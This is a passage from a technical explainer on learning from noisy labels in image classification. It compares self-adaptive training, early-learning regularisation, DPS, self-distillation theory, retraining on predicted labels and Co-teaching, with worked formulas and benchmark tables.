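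The settings varied with network width, though. A network half as wide as the standard one started updating its targets after 80 epochs instead of 40, and each update kept a 0.95 share of the old target instead of 0.9. The smooth curve was therefore produced with settings adjusted to network size, and one fixed setting might not produce it.

Test error in the standard ResNet-18 still rose slightly during training, because the network memorised some wrong labels before the first update at epoch 40. After that, the error fell steadily.

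Networks about ten times smaller than the standard ResNet-18 did worse with self-adaptive training than with standard training. Such small networks underfit the training set, so replacing labels with their predictions can introduce more errors than it removes.

Another reviewer considered this the method's main weakness. No theory predicts whether a network's early predictions on a new task will be good enough, and if they are not, training could enter a "harmful cycle of making wrong predictions". The reviewer also noted that all the experiments used convolutional networks for image classification. On a task like the modular addition described earlier, where networks fit wrong labels first, the early predictions stored in the averages would match those wrong labels.

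### Keeping the label and opposing it

Early-learning regularisation, or ELR, never changes the given labels. Liu and colleagues add a term to the cross-entropy loss that rewards agreement with a running average t of past predictions:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here ⟨p, t⟩ = Σₖ pₖtₖ, which is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, which lowers the loss.

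The targets start at zero and change from the first epoch by t ← βt + (1 − β)p. With β = 0.7, the entries of t sum to 0.30 after one update, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. The extra term is therefore weak in the first epochs, when predictions are poor, which reduces the need for a start epoch.

Liu and colleagues showed that the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y + λg, where

gⱼ = pⱼ(⟨p, t⟩ − tⱼ) / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

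An entry of g is negative if the target gives that class more than ⟨p, t⟩, so gradient descent raises the class that the target favours. Take the same prediction, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the wrong label on the second class, and suppose the average of past predictions is t = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With λ = 3:

- ⟨p, t⟩ = 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59
- g = (−0.36, 0.24, 0.12)
- λg = (−1.08, 0.72, 0.36)
- p − y = (0.70, −0.80, 0.10)
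- Total gradient = (−0.38, −0.08, 0.46)

A step of size 1 against this gradient, applied directly to the logits, would raise the true class's logit by 0.38 and the wrong label's by only 0.08. The probability of the true class would rise from 0.70 to 0.78. Under standard training, a step of the same size would lower it to 0.39.

The ELR term also keeps correctly labelled images influential. Suppose an image has a correct label, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a target of (0.95, 0.025, 0.025). The cross-entropy gradient on the true class is only −0.02, so the image barely contributes to training. With λ = 3, the ELR term adds −0.79. This larger gradient helps stop mislabelled images from dominating the updates, as they do late in standard training.

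This strength has limits, which are easiest to see with two classes. Suppose the target has caught up with the prediction, and the network gives probability p to a class that the label contradicts. The gradient on that class is

p − λ(2p − 1)/2

With λ = 3, this is negative only when p is above 0.75. Below that, the prediction for an image on its own would drift towards the given label. With λ at 2 or less, this would happen at any p, and only the influence of similar images could prevent it. The calculation is the same when the label is right and the prediction is wrong, so ELR can also preserve a confident mistake.

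Averaging can determine whether training on an image favours the true class or the wrong label. If the target in the three-class example were the current prediction instead of the average, the total gradient would be (−0.03, −0.36, 0.39), and the wrong label's probability would rise relative to the true class's. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise dropped to 38% when they used current predictions as targets (β = 0). As long as β was fairly large, its exact value made little difference.

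For CIFAR-100, they used a slower average (β = 0.9) and a stronger term (λ = 7), which they phased in gradually. For that dataset, they also describe updating the labels by multiplying each entry of the label by the matching entry of the target and rescaling the result. This changes only labels that are already soft, as they are with mixup, because a hard label has just one nonzero entry.

### Self-adaptive training and ELR compared

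Both groups tested ResNet-34 with symmetric noise in which the new label could equal the true one. Liu and colleagues trained ELR with two learning-rate schedules. The first divided the rate by 100 at two points. The second, cosine annealing, repeatedly lowered the rate along a smooth curve and then raised it again. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and noise rate | Self-adaptive training | ELR, step schedule | ELR, cosine schedule |
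|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 94.14 | 91.16 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 92.64 | 89.15 | 91.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 89.23 | 86.12 | 88.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 78.58 | 73.86 | 80.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 75.77 | 74.21 | 74.68 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 71.38 | 68.28 | 68.43 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 62.69 | 59.28 | 60.05 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 38.72 | 29.78 | 30.27 |

Self-adaptive training is ahead in every row except CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, where ELR with the cosine schedule is two points higher. Changing the schedule alone raised ELR by almost seven points in that row, which is more than the gap between the two methods in most other rows. The groups also used different batch sizes, numbers of epochs and strengths of weight decay, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence about which kind of target is better. The gap of more than eight points on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise is harder to attribute to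 these differences in training.

The ELR results seem to be reproducible. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) repeated the CIFAR experiments and found results consistent with the originals. ELR+ extends ELR with mixup, a second network and averaged parameters.

### Do running-average targets end up memorising?

The two groups appear to disagree about whether running averages are enough on their own. Liu and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, using a cross-entropy loss without the ELR term. The targets became accurate at first but eventually overfitted the wrong labels, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the ELR term is essential. Self-adaptive training also combines running averages with cross-entropy, and at the same noise rate its targets ended up 94.6% correct.

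The two procedures differ in several ways:

| | Self-adaptive training | Test by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First target | The given label | All zeros |
| First update | After epoch 60 | In epoch 1 |
| Share of old target kept | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weight of each image | Largest entry of its target | Equal |
| Learning rate | 0.1, falling smoothly to zero over 200 epochs | 0.02, divided by 100 after epochs 40 and 80, 120 epochs in all |
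| Given label in the loss | Only through the first target | At full strength throughout |

(The right-hand column assumes that the test followed the published ELR algorithm and its usual CIFAR-10 schedule.)

Ablations by Huang and colleagues rule out most of these differences as the main cause. At 40% noise, accuracy was 90.17% when keeping a share of only 0.6 and 89.58% when starting after epoch 20, and dropping the weights lowered accuracy by 0.15 points. None of these changes brought back the collapse. The ablations changed one thing at a time and did not include the other group's learning-rate schedule, so the schedule or a combination of changes could still contribute.

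The last row of the table gives a much better explanation. In Liu and colleagues' published algorithm, the cross-entropy term always uses the given labels. Removing the ELR term therefore leaves standard training, and the running averages only record the network's predictions. The network memorises the wrong labels as usual, and the averages move towards those labels too.

Liu and colleagues do not spell out this detail of the test. But if the targets had replaced the labels in the loss, starting them at zero would have kept the labels out of training, and the network could not have memorised them. The result is therefore not evidence against self-adaptive training.

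A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative, because the averages did influence training. They kept the cross-entropy with the given label and added λ times the cross-entropy with the running average. (They describe the added term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same gradient if the target is treated as a constant.) The gradient is

(p − y) + λ(p − t)

For the same prediction, label, target and λ as before, the gradient is (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), so the wrong label still gains probability. As the running average t approaches the prediction p, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving only the term that moves the prediction towards the given label. When p = t, the gradient is zero only if both equal that label.

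The experimental results matched this prediction. A small λ did little to prevent memorisation. A larger one delayed it, but the network also fitted its first predictions, including the wrong ones, before it memorised the labels. The added term can even lower the probability of a correct label. This happens for the correctly labelled image with p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a target of 0.95 for the true class, because the average lags behind the prediction.

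A running average can therefore prevent memorisation in two ways. In self-adaptive training, the label's share of the target falls below 1% after 44 updates, so the label no longer has much influence. In ELR, the label keeps its influence, but the opposing term stays strong even when the prediction and the target agree. Adding an ordinary cross-entropy term for the average doesn't reduce the label's influence, and that term weakens as the prediction approaches the average.

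### Gradual replacement without a start epoch

Later methods mostly change how the target shifts from the label to the predictions. *SELC* (Lu and He) also uses a running average of the network's outputs to update the original labels, so the labels' influence gradually falls as that of the predictions rises.

Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, removed the need to choose a start epoch. Their method, DPS, treats the label and each prediction as evidence about the image's class and keeps a count A of how much evidence the target contains. The label starts with a count of c, as if the software had already seen it c times. Each epoch then discounts the old evidence by a factor γ and adds one new prediction:

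t ← (γAt + p) / (γA + 1)

A ← γA + 1

For symmetric noise, Adelöw and colleagues set c to 2,000 and γ to 0.85. These settings determine how much of the target still comes from the given label:

| Epoch | Share of the target from the given label |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 50 | 8% |

The label dominates the target for the first 20 epochs and gradually fades, with little of it left by epoch 50. The count eventually settles at 1/(1 − γ), or about 6.7, and from then on the update is an ordinary running average that keeps 0.85 of its previous value each time. The developer still has to choose when the labels fade, by setting c and γ.

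With noisy labels, DPS also sharpens each target. It raises every entry to the power 1.25 and rescales them, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.77, 0.16, 0.07). If the prediction is still (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient is now about (−0.07, 0.04, 0.03). Training on this target therefore raises the probability of the true class, while a plain running average would only stop training from lowering it. If the top class is wrong, sharpening raises that class's probability in the same way.

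Adelöw and colleagues compared DPS with simple alternatives using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They reassigned labels at random and apparently allowed a new label to equal the true one. One alternative was temporal ensembling, an older method that keeps cross-entropy with the given label and adds the squared difference between the prediction and a running average of past predictions. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, in per cent.

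| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.76 | 81.49 | 63.63 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.86 | 86.39 | 72.89 |
| Temporal ensembling | 93.07 | 90.70 | 72.61 |
| DPS | 93.39 | 90.71 | 77.50 |

DPS has a clear advantage over temporal ensembling only at 80% noise. But comparing the methods at their best epochs probably understates the benefit of DPS, because its accuracy stayed close to its best value until the end of training, while the accuracy of the other methods fell by varying amounts.

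Adelöw and colleagues suggest that DPS does well at high noise because it no longer uses the original labels. This explanation fits the comparison between self-adaptive training and the failed variant of ELR, but their experiments do not isolate it. They changed temporal ensembling into DPS one component at a time, but only on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. In that test, removing the given label from the loss changed accuracy by 0.03 points. Most of the gain, from 75.2% to 78.7%, came from replacing the squared difference with a loss equivalent to cross-entropy.

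On clean data, the main benefit of DPS was better calibration, meaning a closer match between the network's confidence and its accuracy. For a DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two fell from 19.4 to 1.0 percentage points. In the clean-data settings, with c = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the given label still makes up about 61% of each target after 200 epochs, so the targets are hardly independent of the labels after the start, as Adelöw and colleagues describe them.

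DPS does not clearly improve on self-adaptive training either. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, DPS reaches 77.50% accuracy and self-adaptive training reaches 78.58%, but they used different networks, and Adelöw and colleagues did not compare them directly. A much larger gain came from an extra loss term that requires the network to make similar predictions for strongly altered versions of an image. With this term, DPS reached 95.1% at 80% noise, slightly above the best competing method's 95.0%. This version used a different network and longer training. The extra term was also given more weight at higher noise rates, so a developer would have to estimate the noise rate to set it.

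The evidence count assumes that each epoch's prediction is an independent observation. Adelöw and colleagues checked this and found that, over a whole training run, the random variation in one epoch's prediction explained about 0.5% of the variation in the next, as measured by squared correlation. Averaging can therefore remove most of the variation caused by random crops and flips. If the variation is independent from one epoch to the next, a running average that keeps a share α of its old value retains (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the variance, which is 5% at α = 0.9 and 18% at α = 0.7.

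But the calculation first subtracts whatever a network predicts consistently for an image, including consistent mistakes. If a network mistakes the same cat for a dog in every epoch, the running average converges to the label "dog".

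## Why predictions can be more accurate than the labels they were trained on

A running average of a network's predictions removes their random variation, but it makes a good training target only if the averaged prediction is closer to the truth than the given label. It can be closer, even though the network learned from those same labels, because each prediction draws on the labels of many similar images.

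Researchers have analysed this most precisely for self-distillation. A developer trains one model, the teacher, on the given labels, then trains a second model with the same architecture, the student, on the teacher's predictions for the same images. The student can then act as the teacher for another student. The targets stay fixed while each model trains, which makes the mathematics simpler than for self-adaptive training.

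### Averaging the labels of similar images

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derived a formula for the output of every model in such a chain. It rests on these assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and only a last layer is trained on top of them, using cross-entropy with weight decay of strength λ.
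- There are K classes with n training images each, and each class also appears equally often among the given labels.
- Any two images of the same class have features with similarity c, and any two images of different classes have a lower similarity d.
- The logits are small enough for a straight line to approximate the softmax function.

Count the teacher as round 1 and the first student as round 2. After t rounds, the output for a training image is the sum of three parts:

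pᵗ × (the image's own given label)

(qᵗ − pᵗ) × (the average given label of all images in its true class)

(1 − qᵗ) × (the uniform distribution)

The two constants are

p = (1 − c) / (K²nλ + 1 − c)

q = (1 − c + n(c − d)) / (K²nλ + 1 − c + n(c − d))

Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, and q is larger. The model is never given the true classes. The average over the true class appears because images of the same class have similar features, so the label of one image also affects the model's outputs for the others.

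Suppose there are three classes, p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. An image belongs to class 1 but has the label of class 2. Among all the images of class 1, 60% have the correct label, 25% have the label of class 2 and 15% that of class 3. The teacher's output for class 1 is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1/3 = 0.273, and its output for class 2 is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1/3 = 0.633. Later rounds give:

| Round | Weight of own label | Weight of class average | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 (given label) | Class 3 |
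|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 27.3% | 63.3% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 39.9% | 45.3% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 45.3% | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 42.6% | 30.5% | 26.9% |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.6% |

The true class overtakes the wrong label in round 3 (the second student). The image's own label loses half its weight in every round, while the combined weight of the label and the class average falls by only a tenth.

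Jeong and Chung's Theorem 1 turns this into a condition. The model in round t predicts the true class for every training image if, in each class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of any particular wrong label by more than

1 / ((q/p)ᵗ − 1)

In the example, the difference is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The threshold is 1.25 for the teacher, 0.45 in round 2 and 0.21 in round 3.

This threshold keeps falling, so in the formula the true class keeps its lead in every later round. But the lead shrinks by about a tenth per round, and by round 30 it is only 1.5 percentage points, so a small error in training could reverse the prediction. If the given labels are unbalanced, the formula also includes the average label of the whole training set, which fades more slowly than the class average. After many rounds, this term would push the prediction for every image towards the most common label.

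### Training images and new images

The theorem is stated for the whole population of images, but its proof covers only images that have a label in the training set. A new image has no training label, so the first part of the formula disappears. Under the same assumptions, the teacher's output for a new image is a mixture of its class's average label and the uniform distribution. The teacher would therefore classify every new image correctly whenever the true class is the most common label in its class, and distillation could not improve its accuracy on those images.

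The formula explains how predictions for the training images can become more accurate than their labels, but it doesn't directly explain higher test accuracy. However, real images of one class are not all equally similar, so the prediction for a new image may depend heavily on a few mislabelled training images. Replacing their labels with averages should then improve that prediction.

Jeong and Chung found modest gains on test images. They trained only the last layer, using features from pretrained networks (ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet34 for CIFAR-100). Every changed label was wrong. Under their asymmetric noise, one wrong class was twice as likely as each of the others. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

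| Dataset and noise | Teacher | First student | Third student | Student trained on top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70% symmetric | 68.06 | 70.75 | 70.70 | 69.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 85% symmetric | 30.65 | 32.14 | 32.28 | 38.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 85% asymmetric | 24.43 | 21.99 | 21.86 | 24.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% symmetric | 51.17 | 52.88 | 52.71 | 52.03 |
| CIFAR-100, 85% symmetric | 35.31 | 38.32 | 38.42 | 42.20 |

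Nearly all the benefit of ordinary distillation came from the first student, as the formula predicts at 70% noise. With the feature similarities that Jeong and Chung measured on CIFAR-10 and the weight decay they used, p is about 0.32 and q is close to 1. The first student's threshold is then 0.11, which is below the 0.22 difference between the correct share and each wrong share.

The formula also explains the one row where distillation lowered accuracy. With 85% asymmetric noise on ten classes, 15% of a class's images have the correct label and 17% have the most common wrong label. Averaging therefore favours the wrong class, no matter how many rounds of distillation follow.

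The last column of the table shows a variant that replaces the teacher's output with a target of 0.5 for each of its two most probable classes. In the three-class example, the mislabelled image and the images labelled as class 1 get the target (0.5, 0.5, 0), and those labelled as class 3 get (0.5, 0, 0.5). Every target now includes the true class, and the average target is (0.5, 0.425, 0.075). Applying the formula again gives an output of about (0.48, 0.45, 0.06), so a single student is enough to put the true class ahead.

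Jeong and Chung proved that this variant needs only the true class to be the most common label, by any margin. In the experiments, it clearly outperformed ordinary distillation at 85% symmetric noise but did slightly worse at 70%. Giving half the target to another class presumably discards useful information when the teacher's top class is usually right.

### Less variance and more bias

Averaging also has a cost, because it can remove part of the true pattern along with the noise. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, calculated both effects for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The labels here are numbers, each equal to the true value plus random noise with mean zero and variance γ². The student's target is

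w × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − w) × (given label)

so w = 0 reproduces the teacher and w = 1 is full imitation.

The calculation splits the data into independent directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the inputs vary in it. In a given direction, the teacher fits a share a of whatever the labels contain, signal and noise alike, and the student fits a share s:

a = 1 / (1 + λ/σ²)

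s = a(1 − w(1 − a))

The expected squared error in that direction is then

(1 − s)² × (squared signal) + s² × γ²/σ²

The first part is the squared bias, the error from fitting too little of the signal. The second is the variance, the error from fitting noise. As w rises from 0 to 1, s falls, so the bias grows and the variance shrinks.

The table shows the student's error in one direction with λ/σ² = 1 and a squared signal of 1, at a high noise level (γ²/λ = 4) and a low one (γ²/λ = 0.5). The teacher fits half of what the labels contain in this direction.

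| Weight w on the teacher | Share fitted | Squared bias | Variance, high noise | Error, high noise | Error, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 0.333 |
| 0 (teacher) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 (full imitation) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.594 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.660 |

Full imitation cuts the error from 1.25 to 0.81 at the high noise level, but raises it from 0.375 to 0.594 at the low level because the teacher was already discarding too much of the signal there.

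At high noise, the best weight on the teacher's prediction is 1.2, which puts a weight of −0.2 on the given label. If the label is higher than the teacher's prediction, the student's target is lower than that prediction. Das and Sanghavi call this anti-learning. They proved that the best weight always rises with the noise variance and exceeds 1 when the noise is strong enough.

They also analysed two-class classification with cross-entropy, under assumptions much like those of Jeong and Chung. At some noise rates, the teacher repeats every wrong label while a student trained only on its predictions gets every image right. For one strength of weight decay, the theorem guarantees this when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong. With less noise, the teacher can already be right about every image, and with more noise the student fails too. The student's gain in accuracy comes with lower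 confidence on the correctly labelled images.

### Training against the given labels

It may seem reckless to put a negative weight on labels when many of them are correct. The three-class example shows why it can work. The teacher's output contains the image's own label with a weight of 0.5, in addition to the class average. A student with w = 2 gets the target

2 × (0.273, 0.633, 0.093) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.547, 0.267, 0.187)

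The subtraction cancels the image's own label exactly, and the true class leads after one round instead of two. A correctly labelled image of the same class gets the same target, so the true class leads there too. In general, the label cancels at w = 1/(1 − p). A larger w makes the target penalise the given label, which can harm correctly labelled images.

Das and Sanghavi tested different weights on image datasets, again training only the last layer on features from pretrained networks. They replaced some labels with wrong ones, drawn uniformly from all other classes (symmetric noise), from the same group of related classes, or from the five classes that a teacher trained on correct labels was least able to tell from the true one. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

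| Dataset and network | Noise | Teacher | w = 1 | Best w | Accuracy at best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | 50% symmetric | 57.61 | 66.15 | 1.5 | 67.65 |
| Caltech-256, VGG-16 | 50% symmetric | 61.15 | 63.16 | 3.5 | 67.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 50%, related classes | 50.80 | 54.99 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 55.26 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 50%, related classes | 41.60 | 46.89 | 1.7 | 48.83 |
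| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 50%, hardest classes | 48.93 | 50.78 | 1.2 | 50.80 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-34 | 30%, hardest classes | 50.34 | 50.88 | 5.0 | 53.55 |

The best weight was above 1 in every row, although on Food-101 its gain over full imitation was negligible. It also varied from 1.2 to 5, so a developer would have to tune it. Because the best weights in the table were chosen by test accuracy, the results slightly overstate how well the method works.

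The benefit of full imitation grew with the noise, as the ridge calculation predicts. On Caltech-256 with symmetric noise, the student was 0.04 points less accurate than the teacher with clean labels, but 2.5 points more accurate at 10% noise, 6.1 at 30% and 8.5 at 50%. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, the student was 0.2 points less accurate than the teacher with clean labels and 2.1 points more accurate at 50% noise.

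### Would stronger weight decay do as well?

In a single direction, changing the weight decay can achieve anything that distillation can. At high noise, the best student fits a share of 0.2, and so does a teacher with four times the weight decay, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At low noise, a teacher with half the weight decay matches the best student.

Part of the gain on images probably has the same explanation. Das and Sanghavi repeated the Caltech-256 experiment with a fifth of the weight decay. The teacher's accuracy fell to 39.78%, and the best student reached 52.85%, below the original teacher's 57.61%. On CIFAR-100 with noise among related classes, doubling the weight decay raised the ResNet-34 teacher from 50.80% to 54.71%, almost as much as distillation had. Distillation then added another 4.6 points, but the weight decay was not tuned in these experiments, so they don't settle whether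 distillation offers anything beyond well-tuned weight decay.

It can when there are several directions. Suppose the teacher fits 90% of a strong direction and 10% of a weak one. A student that fully imitates the teacher squares both shares, so it fits 81% of the strong direction and 1% of the weak one. The table compares this with two other ways of reducing the strong share to 81%.

| Method | Strong direction | Weak direction |
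|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 90% | 10% |
| Stronger weight decay | 81% | 5% |
| Gradient descent in small steps, stopped early | 81% | 2% |
| One round of full imitation | 81% | 1% |

When distillation and weight decay shrink the strong direction by the same amount, distillation leaves only a fifth as much of the weak direction as weight decay does. This helps if the strong directions contain most of the signal, as they do when they correspond to patterns that many images share. If the weak directions contain important signal, the student loses it.

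Two earlier papers describe the same behaviour in different ways. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies regression with full imitation. As Jeong and Chung summarise it, repeated rounds leave the model with fewer and fewer basic functions to build its predictions from, which at first prevents overfitting but later causes underfitting. According to Das and Sanghavi, *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2019) argues that distillation works by mimicking early stopping, and shows that a version with continually updated soft targets can learn the correct labels from noisy ones. The table fits both descriptions, since distillation acts like a regulariser but is closer to early stopping than to extra weight decay.

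Das and Sanghavi proved that distillation with the best w and λ beats ridge regression with the best λ when the signal is strongest in the directions where the inputs vary most and some further conditions hold. They also proved that in other cases it gives no improvement.

*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) gives a rule for the sign of the best w at any fixed λ. The best w is positive if slightly more weight decay would reduce the teacher's error, and negative if slightly less would, as in the low-noise example. In both cases the best student is strictly better than the teacher. At the λ with the lowest error, the best w is zero and the student equals the teacher.

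The best weight also has a short formula:

w = (R − C) / D

Here R is the teacher's mean squared error, C is the average product of the teacher's error and the error of a fully imitating student, and D is the mean squared difference between their predictions. In the high-noise example, R is 1.25, C is 0.875 and D is 0.3125, which gives 1.2 again. Dang and colleagues estimate all three from the training data, correcting for how closely each model fits that data, so a developer doesn't have to train a student for every candidate weight.

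They also derived a test for whether distillation can beat the best-tuned ridge regression, which compares D with the curvature of the teacher's error around the best λ. The test was positive for two regression datasets, on blog comments and air quality, and negative for a crime dataset and for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 features. The measured errors matched the test result in all four cases. So on CIFAR-10, tuning the weight decay did as well as distillation, at least by squared error and with fixed features.

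Further rounds can help when several directions differ in strength. According to Dang and colleagues, *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) measured the gains from several rounds when the developer tunes λ and w each time and the signal lines up suitably with the directions of the data. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) proves that if the inputs vary strongly in s directions and equally weakly in all others, s rounds are optimal among methods that shrink each direction separately. Intuitively, each round adds an adjustable weight, which can set the share fitted in one more direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, ordinary ridge regression is already optimal.

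These results allow the weight to be chosen freely in each round. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) instead studies full imitation in every round, using a chain of linear models in which each model labels a fresh set of inputs for the next. Each round removes some of the noise but also loses some of the signal, so test error falls until the best stopping round and then rises.

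### Retraining on hard predictions

A developer can also replace each label with the teacher's most probable class and train again. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) proved in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that this can help in a two-class problem. The classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the inputs scatter in d dimensions around two opposite centres, with a gap between the classes. Each label is flipped with probability η. The classifier multiplies each input by its label and averages the results. It predicts +1 for inputs that point in roughly the same direction as this average.

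The prediction for a training example combines a shared part and a private part. If m is the distance from each class to the boundary between them and the scatter has variance 1 in every other direction, the shared part is at least about

(1 − 2η) × m²

and the example's own label contributes about d/n, where n is the number of training examples. When n/d is small, the private part wins and the classifier repeats the given labels, so retraining on its predictions changes nothing. The theorem accordingly requires n/d to exceed 4/((1 − 2η)m²). At 40% noise and m = 1, that is 20 examples per dimension.

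Retraining should help most when the labels are very noisy. If η is the noise rate, the bound on the first classifier's error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to (1 − 2η)², and the bound on the retrained classifier's error at a rate proportional to 1 − 2η. At 45% noise, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. But the constants in the bounds differ so much that they guarantee an improvement only when η is above about 49.96%. The theorem therefore shows that retraining can help, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does at ordinary noise rates.

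In such experiments, Das and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on labels that a privacy method had randomised. The table shows the share of correct training labels before and after replacement, and the test accuracy before and after retraining, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Correct given labels | Correct predicted labels | Test, first training | Test, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.61 | 59.30 | 57.78 | 60.07 |
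| CIFAR-10 | 57.11 | 81.62 | 79.06 | 81.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.73 | 89.28 | 85.18 | 86.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.35 | 24.90 | 23.53 | 24.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.32 | 50.85 | 44.53 | 46.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.09 | 66.51 | 55.75 | 56.98 |

On CIFAR-10, the predictions were 12.6 to 26.7 percentage points more accurate than the labels. Test accuracy improved by only about two points, which is not very surprising because the first network already classified new images about as well as the training images. A second network trained on its hard predictions mostly learns what the first had learned, including its mistakes.

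In the last row, the predictions were slightly less accurate than the labels, but retraining raised test accuracy by 1.2 points, so the share of correct targets can't fully explain the gain. Retraining may also have helped because a network's mistakes tend to follow patterns in the images, so the second network needs less memorisation to fit them than to fit random errors.

Retraining only on the images whose prediction matched the given label worked better in all six cases. In the fourth row, it raised test accuracy to 29.98%, using about 11% of the training images.

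### When the teacher has memorised its labels

All these gains depend on the teacher not fitting its training labels exactly. A teacher that fits them exactly predicts the given label for every training image, so the student's target is w × label + (1 − w) × label, which equals the label for any w. Distillation is then just a second run of standard training, and so is training on the teacher's hard predictions.

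In Jeong and Chung's formula, the benefit disappears as the weight decay λ approaches zero, because p approaches 1 and each image's own label keeps nearly all its weight from one round to the next. They tested CIFAR-10 features with 40% symmetric noise, where every changed label is wrong. With the weight decay they used, the formula implies that the teacher predicts the true class for every training image. With a hundredth of that weight decay, p rises to 0.98 and the true class becomes the top prediction only in round 48. The straight-line approximation to softmax is unreliable for a model that fits its labels this closely, so the exact round number means little.

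Deep networks in standard training end up close to this limit, so a useful teacher has to come from the early-learning phase. Das and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labelled validation images to decide when to stop training, which helps explain why their predicted labels were so good. When they replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34 in the setting of the table's fifth row, the first training reached 37.5% instead of 44.5%, which they attribute to more overfitting. Retraining then gained 1.8 points instead of 2.5.

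The assumption of fixed features is also doubtful for a deep network trained from scratch. In the theory, the noisy labels do not affect which images count as similar. But a deep network learns its features from those labels, and as it memorises them, its later layers may start to represent images with the same wrong label similarly. Averaging over similar images would then reinforce the errors. The image experiments of Jeong and Chung and of Das and Sanghavi avoid this problem by using pretrained features, so they provide little evidence about a network that has already memorised its labels.

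Even good features only roughly satisfy the assumption of equal similarity. On CIFAR-100, Jeong and Chung measured an average similarity of 0.54 within classes and 0.45 between them, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.11, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If a cat image has features that resemble those of dogs, the average for that image includes many dog labels, and further rounds of distillation cannot correct this error.

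## Discarding suspect labels and predicting new ones

Self-adaptive training gradually reduces the weight of every given label, including the correct ones. Other methods first estimate which labels are wrong. They keep the labels that look correct and either drop the other images or replace their labels with predictions. One of them, DivideMix, exceeds 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, although some of its gain comes from additions such as mixup that also help without predicted labels.

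### The small-loss rule

The simplest way to judge a label is by its cross-entropy loss. The small-loss rule keeps the images with the lowest losses and treats their labels as correct.

Discarding high-loss labels works early in training, when the network's predictions still contradict most of the wrong labels and their losses are therefore high. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels, their losses are low too, so a developer has to start discarding labels before then. Training only on the remaining images helps to delay memorisation, because the discarded labels no longer affect the network.

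The rule also discards correct labels on unusual images, because those images have high losses too. Liu and colleagues add that the images it keeps tend to be easy ones, whose small gradients slow learning. These images may also not be varied enough for the network to do well on new images.

### Two networks that select images for each other

A single network that selects its own training images by their low loss can reinforce its mistakes. If a mislabelled image happens to have a low loss, the network trains on the wrong label, which lowers the loss further, so the network selects the image again in the next epoch.

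Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop with two networks that differ only in their initial parameters. For each batch of images:

1. Calculate every image's loss in both networks.
2. For each network, select a fixed share of the batch with the lowest losses.
3. Train each network on the images selected using the other network's losses.

A mislabelled image with a low loss in the first network now goes to the second. The first network trains on it only if the second also gives it a low loss, which is less likely because the two networks make different mistakes.

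The share of images kept in epoch T is

R = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

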